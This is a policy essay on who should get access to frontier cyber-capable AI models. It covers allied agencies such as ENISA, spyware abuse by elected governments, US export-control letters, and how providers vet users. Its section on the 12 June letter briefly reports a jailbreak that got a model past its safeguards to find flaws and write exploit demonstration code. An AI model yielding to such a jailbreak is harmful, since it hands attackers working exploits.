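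Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in June, but the agency didn't start using it then. The two sides still had to agree on how to keep access secure on the European side, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The Commission confirmed access, by then to Mythos 5, only on 10 September. That was five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, whereas ENISA got OpenAI's Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency already had GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It did not get Anthropic's newest version, Mythos 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

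It isn't clear how much of the delay was Anthropic's choice. The security terms took time, and the US government's suspension of Mythos 5 fell in the middle of the talks. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups had called for ENISA to get access. This pressure may have helped, but the Commission hasn't said whether it did. The talks in June were about whether the EU could keep the model secure, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone doubted the EU was democratic.

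Diplomacy may have helped three Japanese banks get access to Mythos. Semafor, citing other reports, wrote that they received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. They might have received it anyway, because large banks would have been strong candidates under Anthropic's own criterion, and the first Glasswing group already included JPMorganChase.

Ukraine would fail a strict treaty test and would have trouble passing a mechanical test of democracy. Its law forbids national elections under martial law, and President Zelensky's elected term ran out in May 2024. The case for including Ukraine is its exposure to attack. Its national incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications, according to OpenAI. The company limited its offer to civilian infrastructure and works with the digital ministry,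 not the army. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the army uses the same power grid and telephone networks as civilians.

### The Commission's action plan

None of these admissions came through a published application process for governments. The lack of such a process is one of the main complaints in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented on 7 July. The Commission accepts that safety may justify restricting access, but objects that providers often don't disclose their criteria or explain how they decide, which may keep European authorities and infrastructure operators from using the models in time.

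The Commission's remedy is a European Blueprint for structured access, a guidance document it planned to write with ENISA by the end of 2026. The Blueprint would give criteria for each type of recipient, such as national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and explain how to identify them. It would also set security conditions, plan for a withdrawal of access and encourage providers to tell the EU early about new programmes. Separately, the Commission would explore buying access jointly with member states.

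The Blueprint would not require a provider to admit anyone, as the Commission says. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for Euronews, concluded that Brussels could offer little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate.

The EU has stronger powers under its AI Act. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to request access to the most advanced general-purpose models for evaluation, to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and to request that it withdraw a model from the market. The Commission could use these powers to find out how dangerous Mythos is, but they don't give a Spanish water company the right to use the model to search its own code.

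A common European standard could still spare providers from judging 27 governments one at a time, but it would be less useful if it treated every authority in every member state as equally trustworthy. The history of spyware is a good reason for the standard to distinguish between them.

### Elected governments that hacked their critics

Spyware is software that secretly takes over a phone, copies its messages and can turn on its microphone. The best-known product, Pegasus, gets in through flaws that the phone's maker hasn't fixed, and a frontier cyber model can help find such flaws. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, said it sold the product only to vetted government agencies for fighting crime and terrorism.

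Poland's government bought Pegasus spyware through its anti-corruption bureau. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. After a change of government, the justice minister told parliament in 2024 that Polish services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them were probably legitimate targets.

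In Hungary, investigators found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, and a senior lawmaker from the ruling party admitted in 2021 that the interior ministry had bought it. The country's data protection authority then found no breach of Hungarian law. That law let the justice minister approve surveillance without a judge, an arrangement that the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against in 2016. If the only test for a partner country is whether its hacking is lawful, the result therefore depends on what that country's own law permits.

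Greece's intelligence service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader, and someone also tried to infect it with Predator spyware. The head of the service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned in 2022. The government admitted the wiretap but denied using Predator, so the evidence against it is weaker than in Poland. Spain's intelligence service acknowledged that, with court approval, it had hacked 18 people connected with the Catalan independence movement.

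All four countries were EU and NATO members with elected governments at the time, so they would have passed both the treaty test and a simple test of democracy. Democracy still has some value as a test, because an elected government that abuses a hacking tool has a harder time hiding it forever, and a provider that learns of the abuse can at least cut off access. Voters in Poland replaced the government, and the next government published the figures. The Emirates' citizens have no comparable way to find out what their government did, or to remove it.

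### Checks that already exist

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. Its code of practice for states, issued in April 2025, is organised around accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The code is voluntary, and Greece is among the governments that endorsed it, so a signature isn't proof of good conduct. The code could be more useful to a provider as a list of questions for a government: who approves hacking, who reviews it afterwards, and what a victim can do about it.

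American law has a stricter check for security aid. The Leahy laws bar the State and Defense Departments from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. Officials examine the particular unit, so one abusive battalion doesn't disqualify a whole army. Under the State Department's version, aid can resume if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

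The Leahy laws would not have covered the spyware cases. In practice, officials apply them to crimes such as torture, killings and enforced disappearances, and hacking a journalist is much less severe. The laws also govern aid from the US government, not a private company's decision to open an account. But a provider could vet each body separately, as officials do under the laws, and set a lower threshold for refusal. In Poland, for example, it could admit CERT Polska, which works within a state research institute, and still refuse the anti-corruption bureau that bought Pegasus.

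### Which body should get the model

The choice of body affects both what a country can repair and how it might misuse the model.

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian cyber agency | Helps many operators at once and normally reports flaws to makers | Security services may borrow its access |
| Intelligence service | Sees foreign attacks early and can keep secrets | Has a reason to keep a flaw quiet and use it |
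| Armed forces | Can examine their own classified networks | Can turn a test exploit into a weapon |
| Infrastructure operator | Has the equipment and can act on the results | May lack staff and good security |
| Software maker | Can repair a flaw for every customer | May leave older products unsupported |

A software maker is the best recipient when one company controls the code. A civilian cyber agency is better suited to government systems and to problems that involve many operators. The case for a military recipient is strongest when it only runs and defends networks, as NATO's communications agency does.

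Among America's closest allies, civilian agencies are hard to separate from intelligence services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. In Australia, the agency that confirmed the country's access to Mythos is a signals intelligence agency. France, by contrast, keeps its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, separate from its intelligence services. A provider that insisted on a purely civilian recipient could admit France more easily than Canada, even though Canada has shared intelligence with the United States for decades.

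The choice of country matters even when the body within it is well chosen. In a state without independent courts, the security services can order a power company to hand over its login. Weaker legal protection strengthens the case for having an outside firm run the model and give the company only the findings.

### Excluded countries that run the same systems

In early June, Chatham House warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American firms for cybersecurity. Access has widened since then, but mostly among rich countries. No country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia appears on OpenAI's July list or among the fourteen that the *Financial Times* named for Mythos. Anthropic mentioned more than 15 countries, so the newspaper's list omits at least two.

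Excluded countries have a good argument for access, largely the same one OpenAI made for allies. They run the same software and connect to the same banks and cables, and an operator with weak security endangers a shared network whether or not its government is democratic. Excluded governments also have to trust that if an allied agency finds a flaw in their routers, it will report the flaw and not use it against them.

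Nobody abroad patches a government's own tax system, so the argument that these countries get the patches anyway is incomplete, as it is for allies.

A better reply is that defenders can get help without their government getting the model. In September OpenAI announced more than 35 products and partner services that use its cyber models, and its $1 billion commitment covers subsidised access abroad. A hospital in Nairobi could in principle buy a scan of its systems without Kenya's security services getting access to the model. This reduces the risk of abuse but leaves the hospital dependent on an American company, which was Chatham House's concern.

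Excluded customers may also turn to other suppliers. Semafor reported in May that the French company Mistral was in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model. According to the German Marshall Fund essay, Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 can, but not what Mythos 5 can. If good substitutes are available, exclusion harms defenders less, but it also does less to keep such tools from governments that would abuse them.

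Chatham House sees two options for middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI of their own. They can align with the United States or with China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for technology. It thinks this can bring real benefits but won't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and it sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and being better defended. Hosting a data centre may therefore not get a Pax Silica member access to a cyber model.

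The other option is to coordinate by sharing threat information and bargaining with the AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House argues that such a bloc would have leverage because the companies want customers' trust and a stable digital system. The EU's experience suggests that this leverage is limited. The EU negotiated on behalf of 27 countries and one of the world's largest markets, but ENISA still waited until September for access to Mythos.

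## Getting legal permission to give foreign users access

In the spring of 2026, no published American rule required a licence to let a foreign government use an AI model over the internet. Anthropic nevertheless told European officials that it needed US government clearance before giving them access to Mythos, and the government blocked at least some of its attempts to admit more partners, according to CNBC and Bloomberg reports relayed by Quartz (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department made this informal veto legally binding by sending Anthropic a private letter that barred every foreign person from using the company's two newest models without a licence from the department.

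### How export law can reach a model that stays in America

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and a company checks whether it needs an export licence for a particular item, country, customer and purpose.

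The regulations also cover "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Releasing technology or source code to someone in the United States is a "deemed export" if that person is not a citizen, lawful permanent resident or refugee. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India.

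BIS can also act without changing its list. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which says that certain exports now require a licence and takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and it often follows them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

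It isn't obvious what the "export" would be with an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities. The easiest to control is the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company that copied them to a server in Warsaw would be exporting them. But someone in Warsaw who uses a model hosted in Virginia never receives the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees.

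The model's answers could also be subject to export controls. An answer containing information needed to build a controlled hacking tool could count as technology, and sending it abroad could be an export. This is plausible for some answers, but it would not apply to most of what defenders ask for, such as an explanation of a crash or a corrected line of code.

The broadest claim is that any use of the model is an export. BIS took the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill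 to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

### The 2025 rule and its eighteen allies

The Biden administration first tried to put AI models on the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is best known for its limits on chips, but it also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for organisations based in the United States or one of eighteen favoured allies.

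Those allies included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not the NATO members Greece, Poland and Portugal. ENISA, based in Athens, and CERT Polska, based in Warsaw, would therefore not have qualified under the exception. Both could still have used a hosted model, because the rule controlled the weights.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Rozenshtein places the withdrawal immediately after Trump's return to office, about four months too early.

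A foreign agency could read the Diffusion Rule to find out how it would be treated, but the June 2026 letter did not list allies or exempt them.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

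In a letter that reached Anthropic three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required an individual licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The requirement covered an allied cyber agency, a Canadian working at an American bank and Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

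Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters therefore reported that the department feared misuse by those services, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The letter mentioned this danger without giving evidence, and Anthropic complained that it lacked specific details.

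The reported reason was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. According to another report, officials were worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this report had a single source and that Anthropic said the government never raised the matter.

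Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it within hours. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This explains the decision for Fable, a mass-market product. Mythos 5 had few users and Anthropic knew who they were, but both Anthropic and its partners employ foreigners. The government later exempted exactly those employees, so they were probably the obstacle.

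Older Anthropic models stayed available. Some of the first Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept using Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

### The return of the two models

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

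He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

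Accounts differ on who regained access to Mythos 5 and when. The German Marshall Fund essay dates its return to 30 June and includes US government organisations among the recipients, while *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic's statement of 30 June is the better guide. It says that the government gave its approval on 26 June, that the company had since restored access for "a set of US organizations", and that it was still working with the government to expand access to other partners, including international ones.

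On the day the licence requirement ended, allied partners were still waiting, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about them. On 1 July, the company added a note that access to both models "is now restored", without mentioning foreign partners. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that foreign institutions' access had been unresolved after the controls were eased.

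| Period (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 in the United States | Mythos 5 for allied agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 June | Public | A small group of partners | Not known who, if anyone, had it |
| 12–26 June | Off | Off | Off |
| 26–30 June | Off | Returning to listed organisations | Licence still required |
| From 30 June | Back on 1 July | Available to approved organisations | No licence required; ENISA's access confirmed on 10 September, date for others unknown |

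It is unclear which model ENISA's agreement covered, because "Mythos" referred to more than one. The German Marshall Fund says it was Mythos 5, but Anthropic made its offer more than a week before it released that model, so the offer was more likely for Mythos Preview. Neither side has published the terms.

The difference matters because the letter of 12 June did not cover Preview. If Anthropic had promised ENISA Preview, the letter didn't forbid delivering it, but the unfinished security talks or the government's informal veto could still have delayed delivery.

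### The government's case for control

The case for controlling access doesn't depend on where the model is, because a working exploit does the same damage whether its author used a model hosted in Virginia or in Moscow. BIS wrote its opinions on cloud software between 2009 and 2014, when no online service could produce a new cyberattack on request. A rival could also distill a hosted model, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

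There is also an argument for a ban that covers every country, at least briefly. Intelligence services could easily evade a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users by using front companies and stolen accounts in friendly states. A public rule would take months, while a letter can stop access the same day.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

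The published evidence for this order is weak, however. When Anthropic tested the jailbreak findings on other models, all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from allied users did little to protect anyone from that exploit.

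There is a better argument for controlling Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and much stronger abilities. But the jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, and it wasn't evidence that any of the vetted organisations using Mythos 5 had misused it.

### The legal case against the order

Critics first dispute that using a model counts as an export. A user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the case, argues that this is not a "release" of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release either.

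The essay answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code, the form it runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

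The object-code comparison mainly helps foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule applies there. ENISA's analysts work in Europe, so their case depends more on whether sending the model's answer to Athens counts as sending the model itself. The three BIS opinions are the critics' best evidence on that question.

A second objection is that the order went beyond the rules it cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. It also asked who in the administration decides whether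 to restore access. Kessler later said that is-informed letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do, but this only partly answers the question about consultation, because the members had asked about a different procedure.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The critics might not have won anyway. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. It cites an earlier Pentagon order against Anthropic that was still in force in June, although one commentator had expected it to fail quickly in court.

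Critics of the blanket ban have the better argument, though a narrower order covering dangerous outputs might survive a legal challenge. The legal merits matter less to an allied agency than how the provider responds. Anthropic complied with the order the same evening, even though it thought the order was unjustified.

### The executive order and GPT‑5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also identify "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order doesn't require companies to take part, but the June letter gives them good reason to, and Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if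 they don't.

OpenAI went through an early version of this process with GPT‑5.6. On 26 June it said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording establishes only that officials knew who the customers were, though it is the basis for describing the government as approving them individually. Officials may have been able to reject customers, but OpenAI didn't say so in the statement.

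According to Axios, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. By August the public could use GPT‑5.6 Sol, so the restriction lasted only weeks. But it gave the government a chance to influence which defenders, at home or abroad, got the model first.

### Three ways to decide who gets access

If the provider decides alone, allies can get access quickly. OpenAI gave the EU access to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May, while Anthropic was telling Brussels that it needed American permission, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, which cites CNBC. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differed and OpenAI may have consulted officials privately. A provider also knows what its model can do and how customers use it. But it can't see secret intelligence about a spy inside a customer's office,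 and it earns money from the customers it approves.

The US government may have that intelligence, which is the best reason to give it a say. But it also has other interests, and CNBC's sources said that in May the administration opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general because it wanted America to stay ahead in AI. A veto for that reason would leave a Belgian hospital less protected without making an American one safer. Allied governments also have to lobby the US government as well as the AI company. In June the EU held talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

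Approving each customer also gets harder as a programme grows. Officials could perhaps review the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing. They could not do the same for the thousands of individual defenders in OpenAI's programme without delaying most of them or approving them after only a cursory check.

A third option is for allied governments to agree on common conditions and exempt users who meet them. The German Marshall Fund essay proposes a transatlantic working group as a start, and Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate guarantees of access. Such an agreement would give allies a say before a decision and let them pool what they know about risky recipients. But it would probably take years, and governments would be tempted to vouch for one another's agencies out of politeness. The United States would still have to write the exemption into its own rules.

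That last step has a precedent. In 2024, BIS created a licence exception for countries that had adopted controls equivalent to its own on certain quantum and chipmaking technologies. Companies can send those items to the approved countries without applying for a licence each time.

Under a similar arrangement for cyber models, governments would agree in advance which kinds of allied bodies qualify, and the provider would choose and vet the users among them. The US government would keep an emergency power to stop a particular user or country if it had evidence of a threat. This might have kept ENISA and other allied defenders from being treated the same as Russian military intelligence during the dispute over Fable's safeguards, though it wouldn't have prevented the dispute itself.

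### Could an existing exemption do the job?

American export law already has an exemption for defensive hacking tools. It grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 the group agreed to control tools that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", meaning software built to get past a computer's protections and then take data or change how a program runs. Security researchers protested that the controls would also restrict their ordinary work. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

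The US version of these controls took effect in 2022, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under ACE, a company can send many controlled cyber tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception has tighter rules for government users in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. It doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

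ACE fits an allied cyber agency well. ENISA is based in Greece, which isn't in the restricted group, so a company could use ACE to send it a controlled tool for authorised tests. Many allied defenders would also be exempt under the legal theory most favourable to the government, that a model's answers are exports. The answers most likely to count as controlled technology are instructions for building intrusion software, and ACE already covers much of that technology.

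But ACE would not have helped them in June. It applies only to certain entries on the control list, and BIS has not put AI models on that list. A general-purpose model such as GPT‑5.6 Sol is hard to describe as specially designed to create intrusion software, though the description might fit GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Lutnick also demanded individual licences under section 744.22, which allows almost no exceptions other than one for the US government's own staff and agencies.

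Two other exceptions have similar limits. Strategic Trade Authorization covers about three dozen friendly countries, including Greece and Poland, and another exception covers certain exports to cooperating governments and NATO bodies. Either could provide an existing list of allies, but neither overrides a letter like the one of 12 June.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is even less suited to an exemption, because its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. The German Marshall Fund essay calls the existing multilateral regimes structurally incapable of keeping up with AI. Allies also don't need Wassenaar's permission, because each member decides for itself which exports to license. They could still usefully copy its tested wording on vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

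BIS could therefore write an exception for allies without waiting for Wassenaar. It could extend ACE to hosted cyber models and state that a general is-informed letter doesn't cancel the exception for named allied agencies. A quicker fix would be to attach a list of exempt organisations, as Lutnick did on 26 June, but with foreign ones included. He could remove them just as quickly, so the published exception would be more useful to the agencies that rely on it.

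### What ENISA would need to check

ENISA is a useful example because it has access to an American model, employs people from many countries and serves 27 governments. Before its analysts use a new model, the agency and the provider should work through these permissions:

1. **What crosses the border.** If ENISA uses a model hosted in the United States, the legal question is about remote access and answers. If the provider installs a copy in Europe, it exports the weights, and the BIS opinions on cloud software no longer help.
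2. **Any licence requirement on that version.** ENISA can't look this up, because is-informed letters are private. It should ask the provider for a written answer. Since 30 June the known answer for Mythos 5 has been that it needs no licence.
3. **The status of the outputs.** The provider should say whether it treats exploit code or instructions as controlled technology, and which exception it relies on. ACE is the likely choice for defensive work in Greece.
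4. **Who will use it.** The agency needs a list of staff and contractors with their citizenship and permanent residence. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The provider must also check American sanctions lists.
5. **Who will see the results.** If ENISA passes controlled technology to an agency in another country, American law may treat this as a new export. Permission for ENISA doesn't automatically cover all 27 member states.
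6. **The US government's informal position.** ENISA should ask whether officials have approved its access, have only been told about it or have not been consulted. Anthropic was still coordinating with them about foreign partners after the formal requirement ended.
7. **Permission in Europe.** ENISA needs consent from the owner of any system it tests. The EU has its own export controls on intrusion tools, so the agency may also need a licence before it sends a working exploit to a software maker outside the EU.
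8. **The next version.** The agency has to repeat the checks whenever the provider changes the model, even if the name on the login page stays the same.

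## Vetting users and supervising what they do

Even when the law allows a provider to serve an allied organisation, the provider has to find out who would use the model, what for, and how well they protect their accounts. By September 2026 OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, including defence and law enforcement bodies. With that many customers, OpenAI will probably approve a few that it shouldn't, and thieves will try to break into the others' accounts, so it also has to supervise what users do. Allied governments have good reason to resist supervision, because a record of how they use the model would show where their systems are weak.

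### From application to first login

A company applies for Daybreak by filling in a form. Persona, an identity verification firm, then contacts the company for a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI makes its own assessment, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Know Your Business checks usually establish that a business exists, who owns it and who may act for it. OpenAI doesn't explain which owners would disqualify an applicant. This question can come up even in allied countries. China's State Grid, for example, bought a quarter of Portugal's grid company in 2012 and 24% of Greece's in 2017. The directors a minority shareholder appoints might see a report on the grid's weak points, even though the shareholder doesn't get a login.

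OpenAI has a separate application form for governments but doesn't describe how it vets them. A ministry has no shareholders to check, so the useful questions are which law gives it its powers, whom it answers to, and whether it shares staff or computers with an agency that hacks.

The provider also has to judge the applicant's purpose. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security skills and planned work, and considers how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. A contract doesn't guarantee approval. Anyone can write a plan for defensive work, so a record of reporting security flaws to vendors is better evidence. For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic takes one application per organisation and aims to reply within seven business days, which is enough time to check documents but hardly enough to inspect an organisation's computers.

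An applicant's security matters because a thief who takes over its account gets access to the same model. OpenAI has published detailed rules on this for individuals, who can get only Daybreak Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that, unlike a password, a thief can't copy. OpenAI also switches off password logins and codes sent by email or text.

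The published rules for organisations are less specific. Organisations in Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's central system, so the employer can shut out anyone who leaves. For GPT‑6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, OpenAI by default also accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a thief who steals an API key must also break into the customer's network. The rule about physical keys doesn't automatically apply to organisations, even though a national agency's account is worth more to a spy than a lone researcher's. OpenAI may set stricter terms in private.

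After approval, the special access stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. OpenAI advises customers to name who will run the first job and who will review it. But a program that connects directly to the model uses a project's key, and anyone who holds the key can use it, so the agency needs its own record of which employee started each job.

Users also accept legal terms that let them work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and that forbid them to resell or share access. These terms are easier to enforce against a company than against a foreign ministry, which may claim immunity from an American lawsuit. The provider's practical remedy against a government is to switch off its access.

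Finally, the provider assigns a tier. OpenAI recommends Blue for most teams, and approval for it doesn't include Red.

| Programme or tier | What it gives | Published conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and some older models | Approval; internal defensive work only |
| Daybreak Red | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models | Separate approval; organisations only; single sign-on |
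| GPT‑6 Cyber | The newer specialised model | Red, plus approval for this model; listed network addresses by default |
| Cyber Verification Program | Reduced safeguards on some Claude models, in Defense and Red Team tiers | Internal work unless Anthropic approves external use; data retention unless exempt |
| Project Glasswing | Mythos-class models | Security requirements that Anthropic did not list in its June announcement |

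Blue has become less useful for the newest models. Its users get normal safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, and only Red users get fewer refusals. A Blue agency that needs fewer refusals has to use an older model or apply again, this time for Red. Anthropic's programme also lagged behind its best model in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos-class access still to come.

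The largest gap in the published rules is the lack of detail on Glasswing's requirements. SecurityWeek describes them as strict, but an allied water company can't tell from that whether to spend first on new logins, a monitoring team or a separate network. Anthropic could publish minimum requirements, such as the use of physical security keys, because knowing that a company uses them doesn't help a thief steal one. It could keep its fraud detection methods secret, since a complete list would also help an impostor prepare.

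OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn an individual's failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This is reasonable for a mass programme where some applicants are dishonest. But an allied government should be able to get a human review, because an error could leave it without a tool in the middle of an attack.

### Which defenders should come first

The application rules don't settle who should get a scarce model first. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 policy paper, proposes a method called differential access, in which developers give defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. The developer first rates the model's cyber skills on a scale based on the UK AI Security Institute's, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). If the model scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another, the developer uses the 5.

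The rating points to one of three approaches. Under *promote access*, the developer releases a lower-risk model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it. Under *manage access*, it vets users and gives them different levels of capability. Under *deny by default*, which the paper reserves for the most dangerous models, it admits only a few defenders and may also run the model itself and give others the results. Daybreak is a form of managed access, while Glasswing began closer to denial by default.

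The paper then rates defenders by maturity and criticality. Maturity means how secure an organisation is and how well it could use the tools, and criticality means how much others depend on it. This produces three types of defender:

- **Keystone defenders** score high on both. Microsoft, Cisco and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre are examples.
- **Low-maturity critical actors** are essential but lack the staff or modern equipment to use the model well, as many energy companies do.
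- **Force multipliers**, such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical themselves, but their discoveries help many others.

The paper gives priority to the first two types. According to the paper, force multipliers would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

Ranking organisations by maturity tends to favour those that are already well defended, although a shared network often fails at its weakest operator. The paper proposes helping weak operators through the firms that equip and protect them. Governments pose a harder problem. The paper lists the US National Security Agency as a keystone defender, although the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. The agency is plainly skilled and important, but rating skill and importance doesn't measure whether an organisation might keep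 a flaw secret in order to use it. The paper recommends excluding applicants with a history of malicious behaviour, but an intelligence service's history is mostly secret.

### Three allied applicants

These hypothetical applicants show how the published conditions and the framework would work together.

| Applicant | Type | Suitable starting access | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National cyber agency | Keystone defender | Blue for most staff, Red for a small research team | No sharing with services that hack |
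| Grid operator | Low-maturity critical actor | Blue, for office systems and a test copy of the control equipment | Outside help, and a person who approves every change |
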